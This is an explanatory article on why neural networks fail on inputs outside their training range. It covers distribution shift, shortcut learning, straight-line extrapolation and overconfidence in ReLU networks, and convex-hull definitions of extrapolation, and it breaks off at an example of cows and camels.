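# Why neural networks fail on inputs outside their designed range, and why engineers restrict those inputs

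## What it means for an input to fall outside a network's range

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Engineers use networks to read X-rays, transcribe speech, steer cars and monitor machinery, mostly because nobody can write down the rules for these tasks. A network can work well on the kind of input its makers trained and tested it for but fail on another kind, often with no outward sign. It can also fail on input that looks ordinary because something that used to accompany the right answer, such as the grass behind a cow, has changed. Engineers address both weaknesses partly by training better networks and partly by restricting the inputs a network may act on.

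### Fitting a network and testing it

Suppose a factory wants a warning when a pump's bearing is worn. It fits each pump with two sensors, one for vibration and one for casing temperature, which mostly follows room temperature. A mechanic opens several hundred pumps and records each bearing as worn or sound. Each pump's two readings and the mechanic's finding make one example.

The network takes the two readings and returns "worn" or "sound". Its adjustable values start out random, so its early answers are useless. The computer scores each answer with a loss function, ℓ, which is small for a right answer and large for a wrong one. It then nudges every adjustable value in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of examples. After many rounds the average loss over the n examples is low:

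R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network, xᵢ the pair of readings from pump i, and yᵢ the mechanic's finding. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, as the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains. The factory cares about the risk, which is the average loss over the whole population the examples came from. Nobody has the whole population, so engineers minimise the empirical risk and hope that the risk falls too. The population's inputs and answers, with their frequencies, make up the training distribution.

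To check how well a network handles new examples, engineers set some examples aside before training and score the finished network on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for treating this score as an estimate of the risk. The test examples must have played no part in making the model, they must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. If a factory's test meets these conditions, its engineers know roughly how often their monitor will err on pumps like those in the test. They can apply the estimate to pumps in another building only if someone can argue that those pumps are similar in the ways that matter.

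Because the score is an average, it can also hide failures within the training distribution. If one pump in a thousand is an unusual make and the network gets all of those pumps wrong, accuracy drops by only a tenth of a percentage point.

### Support and distribution shift

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Extrapolation means prediction for inputs outside the support of the training distribution. An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never, so it can still lie inside the support.

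The support can have gaps between its lowest and highest values. In an experiment in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), the only supported inputs were 0 and 1. All the models predicted well at those two values, but each behaved differently in the gap between them. However, according to the same paper, a network designed to treat a shifted input like the original will behave predictably on shifted inputs, even outside the support.

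Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs and answers met in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as an inequality between joint distributions, P(X, Y) in training ≠ P(X, Y) in use, where X is the input and Y the answer. The usual textbook division goes by which part of the joint distribution moves:

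- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but the rule linking input to answer stays the same. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons, and a cartoon cat is still a cat.
- Label shift: the answers change in frequency, but each answer keeps its usual appearance. A disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay as they were.
- Concept shift: the link itself changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and a patient who did not qualify last year now does.

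Liu and colleagues classify distribution shifts by cause, as selection bias, spurious correlation or label shift. Other papers use different categories, so the same shift can have different names.

No classifier can stay accurate under every possible shift in its data. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an absurd example in which the pictures stay the same but all cats now count as dogs and all dogs as cats. It would be impossible to detect this change from the pictures alone. Any claim that a network is robust therefore assumes some limit on how the world may differ from the training data.

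The standard correction for covariate shift is to retrain the network with each training example x weighted by p(x)/q(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in training. If hot pumps are rare in training and common in use, the few hot examples count for more. This correction fails for inputs outside the support of the training distribution, where q(x) is zero and the weight is infinite. The training data contains no such examples to reweight, so the factory needs new data or a justified assumption about how the pattern continues.

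### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the right answer, and a spurious feature is one that goes with the right answer in training without determining it. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with bird photographs in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, but a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. They point out that which feature is core depends on the task. If the aim were to sort the pictures by habitat, the water would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world, like this one, from those created by how the data was collected. A photographer's signature that happened to appear only on the waterbird pictures would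 be the second kind.

A shortcut is a decision rule based on spurious features that works in training but fails once those features stop matching the answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer. At least three rules fitted the original pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set split off at random from the same collection, however large it is, has the same arrangement, so testing on it cannot reveal which rule the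 network learned.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which covers any trained predictor. Under this definition, a feature is spurious if in training it carries information about the answer beyond what the core feature carries, but in use it carries none. The definition is precise, but it excludes the stars and moons example, where shape alone determines the answer and location adds nothing. The network used location anyway, and training often produces a reliance on shortcuts even when a core feature is available, so the broader definition is more useful.

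"Situational bias", a network's dependence on the circumstances that surrounded its training examples, is not a standard term. Steinmann and colleagues list the names researchers use: shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour. The last is named after a horse who seemed to understand spoken questions until investigators found that he was reading the questioner's face. Geirhos and colleagues add "dataset bias". Anyone searching the literature has to try all of these names because separate groups have used different ones for the same problem.

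### Three ways for an input to be unfamiliar

Suppose the factory's training data came from pumps in good condition in a cool hall and worn pumps in the boiler room. The good pumps all had casings at 40 to 60 °C and vibration of 1 to 4 millimetres per second, while the worn ones were at 60 to 80 °C and 3 to 8 millimetres per second. The engineers add a range check that rejects any reading outside 40 to 80 °C or outside 1 to 8 millimetres per second. They also consider checking whether the two readings belong together.

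| Case | Readings in use | Range check on each sensor | Check on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range value | 110 °C, 5 mm/s | rejects | rejects |
| Unfamiliar combination | 45 °C, 7.5 mm/s | accepts | rejects |
| Broken association | 50 °C, 3.5 mm/s, from a worn pump in the cool hall | accepts | accepts |

At 110 °C the network has to extrapolate in the simplest sense. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) notes that researchers rarely define extrapolation formally, and defines it as this case, where at least one feature lies above or below every value it took in training. A range check on each sensor tests only for that condition.

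A cool pump that shakes violently passes the range check, since the training data contain plenty of cool pumps and plenty of violent shaking. They contain no pump with both. Quality-control engineers have long known this problem. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, works through 20 small batches with two measurements that normally rise and fall together. Batches 10 and 20 look normal on the chart for each measurement and fall outside the joint limit. The joint check computes

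T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ say how many standard errors each batch average lies from its usual value, and ρ is the correlation between the measurements, about 0.92 in these data. A batch one standard error high on both measurements scores about 1. A batch one standard error high on one and one standard error low on the other scores 25, far over the limit of 11.04, although a chart for a single measurement normally raises no alarm until three standard errors.

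The error on the worn pump in the cool hall is harder to catch. Between 3 and 4 millimetres per second, the training data include both sound and worn pumps, and only temperature separates them. The network therefore classifies a cool pump in that band as sound, which was correct for every such pump in training. When someone moves a slightly worn pump into the hall, its readings are identical to those of a sound pump the network has already seen, so no check on these two numbers can catch the error. The engineers would need other information, such as the pump's history. By the textbook formulas this counts as concept shift, because the same readings now go with a different answer, even though nobody has changed what "worn" means.

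In photographs, the last two cases often occur together. A cow on a beach is an unfamiliar combination of animal and background, and the background no longer predicts the correct answer. The distinction still matters for safeguards because engineers can specify sensor ranges far more easily than they can list every association the training data happened to contain. They can write those ranges into an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work.

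Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to force a wrong answer. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) classifies them as a special kind of out-of-distribution input. Lohn remarks that snow will not change the way it falls to defeat a classifier, and none of the three cases here involves an attacker either.

### Brittleness

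Lohn also gives the usual definition of a brittle component, which is one that works very well within some bounds and breaks easily beyond them. He disputes that either half of this definition describes neural networks. The first half is doubtful because the best image classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in a hundred uses, even on data like their training data. The least demanding failure rate in aviation standards is one per thousand hours, and a system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet it.

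One researcher took a thousand photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and degraded them in ten ways, such as blur, noise and darkening, at ten strengths each. The five networks he tested, all old designs now, mostly lost accuracy gradually, though it sometimes dropped steeply. Published results for a speech recogniser showed a similar decline. It got about 5% of words wrong on clean recordings, slightly fewer than human listeners did, and about 22% wrong on real noisy recordings, where people got 12% wrong.

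The finding is a useful corrective, but it does not rule out brittleness, because these curves are averages. Average accuracy can fall gradually even if the network's answer for each photograph flips suddenly from right to wrong, as long as different photographs flip at different strengths of blur. For someone relying on the answer for one photograph, the failure would still be sudden. Blur and noise also leave objects in their usual surroundings, so the experiment barely tests whether the network relies on shortcuts.

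### What each kind of evidence can show

No amount of data from inside a finite training window can determine how a process behaves outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that, for any such window, infinitely many processes agree inside it to any chosen tolerance and differ arbitrarily outside. This result does not predict how a particular network will behave outside the window. Some theorems do, but only under certain conditions, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that people often overstate them. The best-known one covers ReLU networks, whose units output zero when the sum of their inputs is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Rocha and colleagues measured a network with smoother units and found that the network as a whole did not behave as they would have expected from a single unit.

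A controlled experiment can identify a cause, because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the right answer fixed. Tanaka and colleagues did this with models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order doesn't change the right answer. After the stretching, the R² of the model with all the available features fell from 0.85 to 0.23 (1 is a perfect fit), so part of its good score had come from information that the algorithms ignore. Such an experiment doesn't show how often these changes occur in practice, or whether another design would fail in the same way. For example, Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network, the usual type for images, could not have taken the location shortcut in their stars and moons example.

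*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that rankings of image models carry over to new datasets surprisingly well, but accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. A buyer can therefore learn which network is probably better, but not how often it will fail in their factory. Rankings can also change when models rely on shortcuts. Tanaka and colleagues also trained a model only on features that the stretching cannot alter, and it scored 0.45 both before and after stretching. It ranked well behind the other model on the ordinary test but well ahead on the stretched data.

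Field records are the only direct evidence that these failures happen in real use and do harm. They seldom give a failure rate, because nobody counts the failures that go unnoticed, and they seldom isolate a cause. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The start-up took its sick samples from patients and its healthy ones from university students. The two groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and drinking, and a classifier could have separated them almost perfectly using any mixture of these. If the test had failed in clinics, the failure alone would not have shown which differences the classifier was using.

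## What mathematics says about predictions beyond the training data

Training data alone cannot determine how a pattern continues outside the data's range, so any prediction there depends on an assumption. A network's design supplies that assumption, even if its engineers never thought about it. Mathematicians have worked out this assumption fairly exactly for ReLU networks, which continue in a straight line far enough from the training data. This suits some tasks but produces large errors on others, often with high confidence.

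### Curves that agree only inside the training range

Take the sine curve and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers that imitates the sine near zero:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007, with the largest gap at the ends. At 2π, the sine is 0 but the polynomial is 11.9, and at 3π the polynomial is 796.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, a network with five hidden layers was trained on exact values of sin x for x between −π and π. Its error, as a percentage of the average size of the true values, was 0.3% inside that range and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network given sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the range. Each pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and the training range covers the whole circle, so even x = 8 gives a point that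 the training examples cover. Choosing these inputs means assuming that the pattern repeats, and if the polynomial had been the true curve, the same predictions would have been off by almost 100%.

With noisy readings, no clever test on the training range can reliably tell such curves apart. The same paper proves a limit on any procedure that picks the true curve from n readings. For at least one of the two curves, its chance of being right is at most

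Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where ε is the typical gap between the curves inside the range, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at zero and rises towards 1. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. If the noise is 0.1, a thousand readings give at most a 59% chance, and it takes about 50,000 to reach 95%. About twelve readings at x = 4 would do as well, because the curves are already 0.095 apart there. In cases like this, a little data from just beyond the planned range is worth far more than a lot from inside it.

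The scale used to fit the data can also affect how accurate predictions are outside the training range. The curves x² and 4^(x−1) both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay fairly close in between, but at x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144. In an experiment with noisy samples of x² between 1 and 2, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of both x and the answer had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the answer alone had an error of only 3.2% inside the training range, but more than 9,999% outside it.

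### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A ReLU unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called a bias. Plotted against a single input, the unit's output is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping line on the other. A layer adds up many such shapes, and their sum is also made of straight pieces. Further layers add more kinks, but the number is always finite.

With several inputs, the pieces are flat facets, each covering a region of the input space. Within a region, the same units are on, so the network reduces to one linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, with V and a fixed. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, rely on there being finitely many regions, each of them convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A straight path that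 leaves a convex region cannot return to it, so a straight path that continues outward forever eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, a single linear formula gives every prediction.

This argument leaves open how far out the last region begins, and it could be a very long way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, give a rate. Pick a direction v from the origin, go out a distance t, and take a further step h. Their Theorem 1 concerns the slope over that step:

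[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β as t → ∞

The slope approaches a constant β, which depends on the training data and the direction. The gap between the slope and β shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), where t is the distance along that direction, so doubling the distance roughly halves the gap.

The theorem assumes a two-layer network trained to minimise squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. In that regime the network is infinitely wide, its random starting values have a particular scale, and training takes infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, using more than 2,000 combinations of task, data and settings. For each combination, they computed predictions along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training data and continuing outward for about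 ten times the training range. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction.

The paper's main text reports an R² above 0.99 in every case, but its appendix gives the more careful figure of over 96% of cases. The threshold is less strict than it sounds, because a true parabola over such a stretch would score about 0.95. Still, the result shows that the networks' predictions usually start to straighten close to the training data, at least in these small tasks with one to eight inputs.

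Suppose a ReLU network learns x² from examples between −3 and 3, and its last straight piece runs from x = 2 to x = 3. If that piece joins the true values 4 and 9, its slope is (9 − 4)/(3 − 2) = 5, and the network continues along the line 5x − 6 beyond x = 3.

| x | True value, x² | Last piece from 2 to 3, 5x − 6 | Tangent at 3, 6x − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 27 |
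| 10 | 100 | 44 | 51 |

The line's error is at most 0.25 between x = 2 and x = 3, but it is 56 at x = 10. The network's behaviour at x = 3 gives no sign of this larger error.

The last column shows why more data from the same range hardly helps. Extra examples can make the last piece shorter and bring its slope closer to 6, the slope of the curve at x = 3, but a straight line with exactly that slope still falls 49 short at x = 10. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with twelve-unit ReLU networks, using 5 to 150 examples. The extra examples cut the error inside the range from about 0.40 to 0.05, mostly because training placed the kinks better, but training still could not place useful kinks where there were no examples.

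Networks with smoother units fail differently. A sigmoid unit flattens out on both sides, so Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network, trained on the same parabola, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that networks of sigmoid or tanh units approach a constant exponentially fast as a single input moves away from the training interval.

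The behavior of GELU outside the training range is less obvious. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU and is standard in transformers, the design behind most language models. A single GELU unit rises on one side and fades to zero on the other, but Rocha and colleagues' network had some units that rose to the left and others that rose to the right, and its output rose on both sides. At x = 200 and x = −200 it predicted between 1,100 and 1,200, where the true value is 40,000.

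### Confidence far from the data

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

confidence in class k = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fᵣ)

Confidence depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes whose scores differ by 0.5t at distance t, the confidence in the leading class is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5t)), which is about 0.73 at t = 2, 0.993 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 20. It rises only because the two scores follow straight lines with different slopes, so the gap between them keeps growing, even though the network has no more evidence at t = 20 than at t = 2.

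Hein and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 generalizes this. Suppose no two classes have exactly the same slopes in any region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. Then for almost every input x, multiplying x by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1. A fault that multiplied both readings of the factory's pump monitor by a large enough factor would therefore bring a ReLU network's confidence close to 1 for one of the two classes, worn bearing or sound bearing.

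Temperature rescaling, a common correction for overconfident networks, divides all the scores by a constant T before applying the softmax. It works well enough on inputs similar to the training data, but the network still becomes overconfident at a greater distance from that data. With T = 5 in the example, the confidence is 0.73 at t = 10 and reaches 0.993 at t = 50. Letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low does not help either, because these distant inputs get some of the highest confidence.

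The theorem does not apply as stated to digital images, because their pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely. But networks can still be overconfident on images within that range. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network gave 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. They then cut every pixel value back to the permitted range, which left mostly white pictures, and the network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them. Its average confidence on unscaled noise images was 83%, which is lower but still too high for images that show nothing.

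One proposed remedy is to train networks to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for a similar image that drew more confidence, and penalised any confidence on the images they found. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, without increasing its ordinary test error. But its confidence on photographs from a related collection with other classes was still 0.76. The theorem also still applies, because the network is still a ReLU network. Scaling up noise images could still raise its confidence to 99.9%, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

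Other designs avoid the problem altogether. In a radial-basis network, each training example xₗ contributes to the scores through a bump that fades with distance:

fₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

The value γ controls how fast the bump fades. If γ = 1, an example at distance 1 contributes 37% of its full weight, and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.01%. When an input is far from every example, all the scores are close to zero, so each of K classes gets a confidence of about 1/K, or 50% with two classes. Hein and colleagues prove this and give the distance beyond which it holds. They considered proving the same guarantee for a class of neural networks an important open problem.

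Adding a "none of these" class to a ReLU network and training it on miscellaneous unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that the network will choose that class far from the training data. The new class adds one more linear score, and in any given direction the score that rises fastest ends up highest, which may well be the score for "cat". *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by computing the extra score from the squares of the network's last internal values, with positive weights only. The extra score then grows with the square of the distance while the others grow in proportion to the distance, so in a ReLU network it eventually becomes the highest in almost every direction.

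The extra class may not get the highest score until t is large. For example, if the best ordinary class scores 0.5t and the extra class scores 0.01t², the extra class scores higher only when t is above 50. At smaller values of t, the result depends on what the extra class learned from its training examples.

Rashid and colleagues also note that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values separately for each input, keeps the scores bounded and so prevents confidence from rising all the way to 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales using statistics from the training data, does not bound the scores. The protection from layer normalisation is weak because the bound may still allow a confidence of 0.999, so engineers often add a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs as a run-time monitor.

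### When extrapolation succeeds

Continuing in a straight line causes errors only when the true relationship is not linear. Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers linear targets, where the answer is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. Under the same idealised assumptions as before, a two-layer ReLU network learns to predict a linear target correctly at any distance, provided that there are enough training data and they extend from the origin in every direction. For d inputs, 2d carefully chosen examples are enough if they form one opposite pair along each of d perpendicular directions, so four would be enough for the pump's two sensors.

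When Xu and colleagues broke the condition on directions by holding one input constant in training, or by allowing only positive values for some inputs, ordinary networks made much larger errors outside the training range, even though the target was still linear. Temperatures in a factory are all positive, so raw readings would fail the condition unless someone first subtracted the average. A photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts also lacks some directions, and such missing combinations are one source of shortcuts.

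A ReLU network can extrapolate some functions that have kinks. The function |x|, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers, is two straight lines that meet at zero. According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero extrapolates |x| with almost no error. They distinguish two requirements for success. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must cover every kink. For example, a ReLU network could represent a sawtooth function with fifty teeth, but if it trains on only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

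For curved targets, engineers can build the curved part into the network and leave only a linear part for training. Xu and colleagues explain this with shortest routes on a map. The length of the shortest route to a town can be found by adding, for each neighbouring town, the shortest distance to that neighbour and the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest total. If the designer builds the step of taking the smallest total into the network, the trained part only has to learn to add two numbers, which is linear. Designers more often build in a sum, so the trained part has to approximate the minimum, which it can do within the training range but not outside it.

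Their experiments supported this. One simpler task was to find the largest number of links at any point of a network diagram. They trained models on diagrams with 20 to 30 points and tested them on diagrams with 50 to 100. Models with a built-in maximum extrapolated well, unlike models with a built-in sum. The built-in operation made much less difference within the training range, so an ordinary test on diagrams of that size would not have shown which models would extrapolate well.

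Changing the inputs can also help a network extrapolate. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network would have to learn that the pull between them varies nonlinearly with distance. Xu and colleagues computed the pull for each pair of bodies and supplied it as an input. This added no new information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but it improved predictions for masses and distances outside the training range.

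Transforming the inputs well does not always let a network predict beyond its training data. When trained on x² between 1 and 2, a network that received logarithms still erred by 83% out to x = 10, although a straight line fitted to the same logarithms erred by only 3.2%. Taking logarithms brings the new inputs closer together but leaves them outside the training range, whereas in the sine example, representing the inputs as points on a circle brought them inside it.

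In all these cases, a person built knowledge of the task into the design. Pre-training can play a similar role, and it can help or hurt the predictions. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* also tested TimesFM, a forecasting model pre-trained on many other time series. TimesFM continued a stretch of the sine curve with an error of 8.9%, far better than the network trained from scratch. When given the same stretch of the Taylor polynomial, it again predicted something like a sine curve, and its error was almost 100%.

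*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) gives the strongest recent guarantees. It covers holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their behaviour in one area constrains their behaviour elsewhere. Many quantities that engineers compute from physical equations are holomorphic functions of their inputs. The training inputs fill a box that runs from −1 to 1 in every dimension, and the guarantees concern how much larger a box the predictions can cover.

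For a box that reaches out to ω in every direction, part of the condition is

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Here B is the sum of the function's roughness in each of its inputs, ε is a fixed allowance, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If this condition holds, along with another on how quickly the roughness falls from one input to the next, then, apart from a contribution from noise, the worst error anywhere in the larger box shrinks roughly like m^(1 − 1/p) as the number of examples m grows. With p = ½, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. The condition becomes stricter quickly as the box widens. For the same p, a box 25% wider than the training box requires 7B < ε, and one 67% wider requires 26B < ε.

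Having many inputs can help with extrapolation. Adcock and colleagues assume that the function is smoother in some inputs than in others, as it often is when a few quantities matter most. Predictions can then reach much further in the smoother inputs, and with infinitely many inputs there need be no fixed limit on how far. For a function of a few inputs, the error of stable extrapolation shrinks far more slowly than the error inside the training range. With very many inputs, learning is already slow inside the range, and moderate extrapolation need not slow it further.

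These results do not contradict the argument from underdetermination, because they assume something about the true function that is hard to verify from data. The theorem is also limited to specially constructed networks of tanh units, and it assumes that training finds the best possible fit. But in an experiment from the same paper, a standard network was trained to compute the weight of an aircraft wing from its design, and its error outside the training range kept falling as examples were added, though more slowly than inside.

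### The drift towards a constant guess

Large networks that work on images or text often behave more mildly on distant inputs than the theorems suggest. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions tend to drift towards one constant answer, usually close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the mix of classes in the training data. If nine in ten pumps in that data were sound, it would be "90% sound".

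The researchers tested this on eight datasets of images and text, using convolutional networks, transformers and three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a new set of inputs was, they trained a separate simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the simple model could do this, the closer the main network's predictions usually came to the constant guess.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, training shapes each layer to respond strongly to a few patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal gets weaker at each layer. Little of the signal is left by the last layers, and the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. When Kang and colleagues computed the output from the biases alone, it was close to the constant guess.

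Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. Adversarial images of digits produced stronger internal signals than normal digits and moved the predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted as expected when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher and higher ages when they had scattered bright and dark specks. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They do not yet know which properties of an input determine whether the drift occurs.

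This finding is compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem on overconfidence, which concerns inputs that grow without limit, because a blurred or sketched photograph stays within the normal range of pixel values. Rocha and colleagues add that runaway straight-line predictions occur mainly in networks that predict an unrestricted number from a few inputs, without normalisation. The pump monitor, with its two sensor readings, is closer to that type. The drift is also often incomplete. In Hein and colleagues' measurements, for example, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on photographs like those it was trained on and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes.

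Whether a constant guess is safe depends on the value guessed. The pump monitor might guess "sound" for every unfamiliar pump, and it would then raise no alarm for one with a failing bearing. Rocha and colleagues suggest that a plausible middling answer may be more dangerous than an absurd one because it attracts less suspicion.

Kang and colleagues used this drift toward a constant guess to make a network decline to answer on unfamiliar images. They trained it to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Declining earns more, so the network declines when its predictions are close to these averages. As the images became less familiar, this network declined more often, while a standard classifier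 almost never did.

### What counts as outside when there are many inputs

With two sensors, it is easy to plot the training data on a chart and see whether a new reading lies outside them. A natural boundary is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every training example. On the chart, the hull looks like a rubber band stretched around all the points. Many researchers define extrapolation as prediction outside this hull.

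The definition stops being useful when there are many input variables. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly inside if N is above it. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion examples. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 dimensions, it is about 10¹¹⁵. Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so the exact numbers do not apply to them, but the exponential growth does.

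A point lies inside the convex hull of the training data only if, in every direction, some training example lies at least as far out. A few examples can meet this condition in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions there are so many directions that nearly every new point lies farther out than all the training examples in some of them. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), new points fall outside the hull even without distribution shift, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary.

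Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they considered more pixels. The share also fell when they used a network's internal values, which describe an image more compactly. They randomly picked some of the 512 internal values of a network already trained on ImageNet. With 10 values, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

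They conclude that today's networks are almost always extrapolating in this sense, often with excellent results, so whether an input lies outside the hull is a poor guide to whether the prediction will be right. This is a fair criticism of using the hull to judge predictions, but it does not show that networks work well on inputs unlike their training data, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. An input's distance from the hull may matter more, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes that distance as significant but limited for ordinary test images.

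Defining extrapolation by the hull also gives different results from defining it by the support. If the only possible inputs are 0 and 1, then 0.5 is inside the hull but outside the support. A new photograph from the same camera in the same place is inside the support but almost certainly outside the hull. The support is the better definition for theorems, but an engineer has only a finite set of examples and cannot determine the support of a high-dimensional distribution from them.

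Simple range checks have a similar problem. Suppose a machine has 500 independent sensors, and engineers set each sensor's limits at the lowest and highest values in 1,000 training examples. An ordinary new reading from any one sensor has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside those limits. The chance that at least one of the 500 readings does so is about 63%, so the check would reject most normal inputs. With two sensors, the chance is about 0.4%.

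Engineers who use a fitted model to search for the best design or schedule must also keep the search within inputs where the model is valid, and some use the convex hull of the training examples as the boundary. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that the hull becomes useless once there are more input variables than examples, since almost no new point will fall inside it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) says the hull may be too conservative when there are many input variables, and describes an enlarged hull that lets the search go somewhat beyond the examples.

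Distance can also be measured by how the network treats its inputs. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends a formula for a trained network's prediction, which is the sum of its prediction before training and a weighted sum over the training examples. An example gets a large weight if small changes to the network's adjustable values have similar effects on the network's outputs for that example and for the new input. Two photographs can be close by this measure even if they differ in almost every pixel, or far apart even if they look alike.

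## Why training favours background cues over the thing to be recognised

A network can come to rely on the background even when every training photograph shows the object clearly. Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss soonest, which is often a simple background cue. Once that cue gives the right answer for most images, the remaining errors do little to train the network to use the object. Researchers have proved this for a small network on an artificial task. Under a rival account, a network can fail on new backgrounds even when the background was unrelated to the answer in training.

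### A thousand photographs of cows and camels

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs, 500 of each animal. In 950 of them, the cows are on grass and the camels are on sand. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. A rule based only on the background classifies 95% of the photographs correctly.

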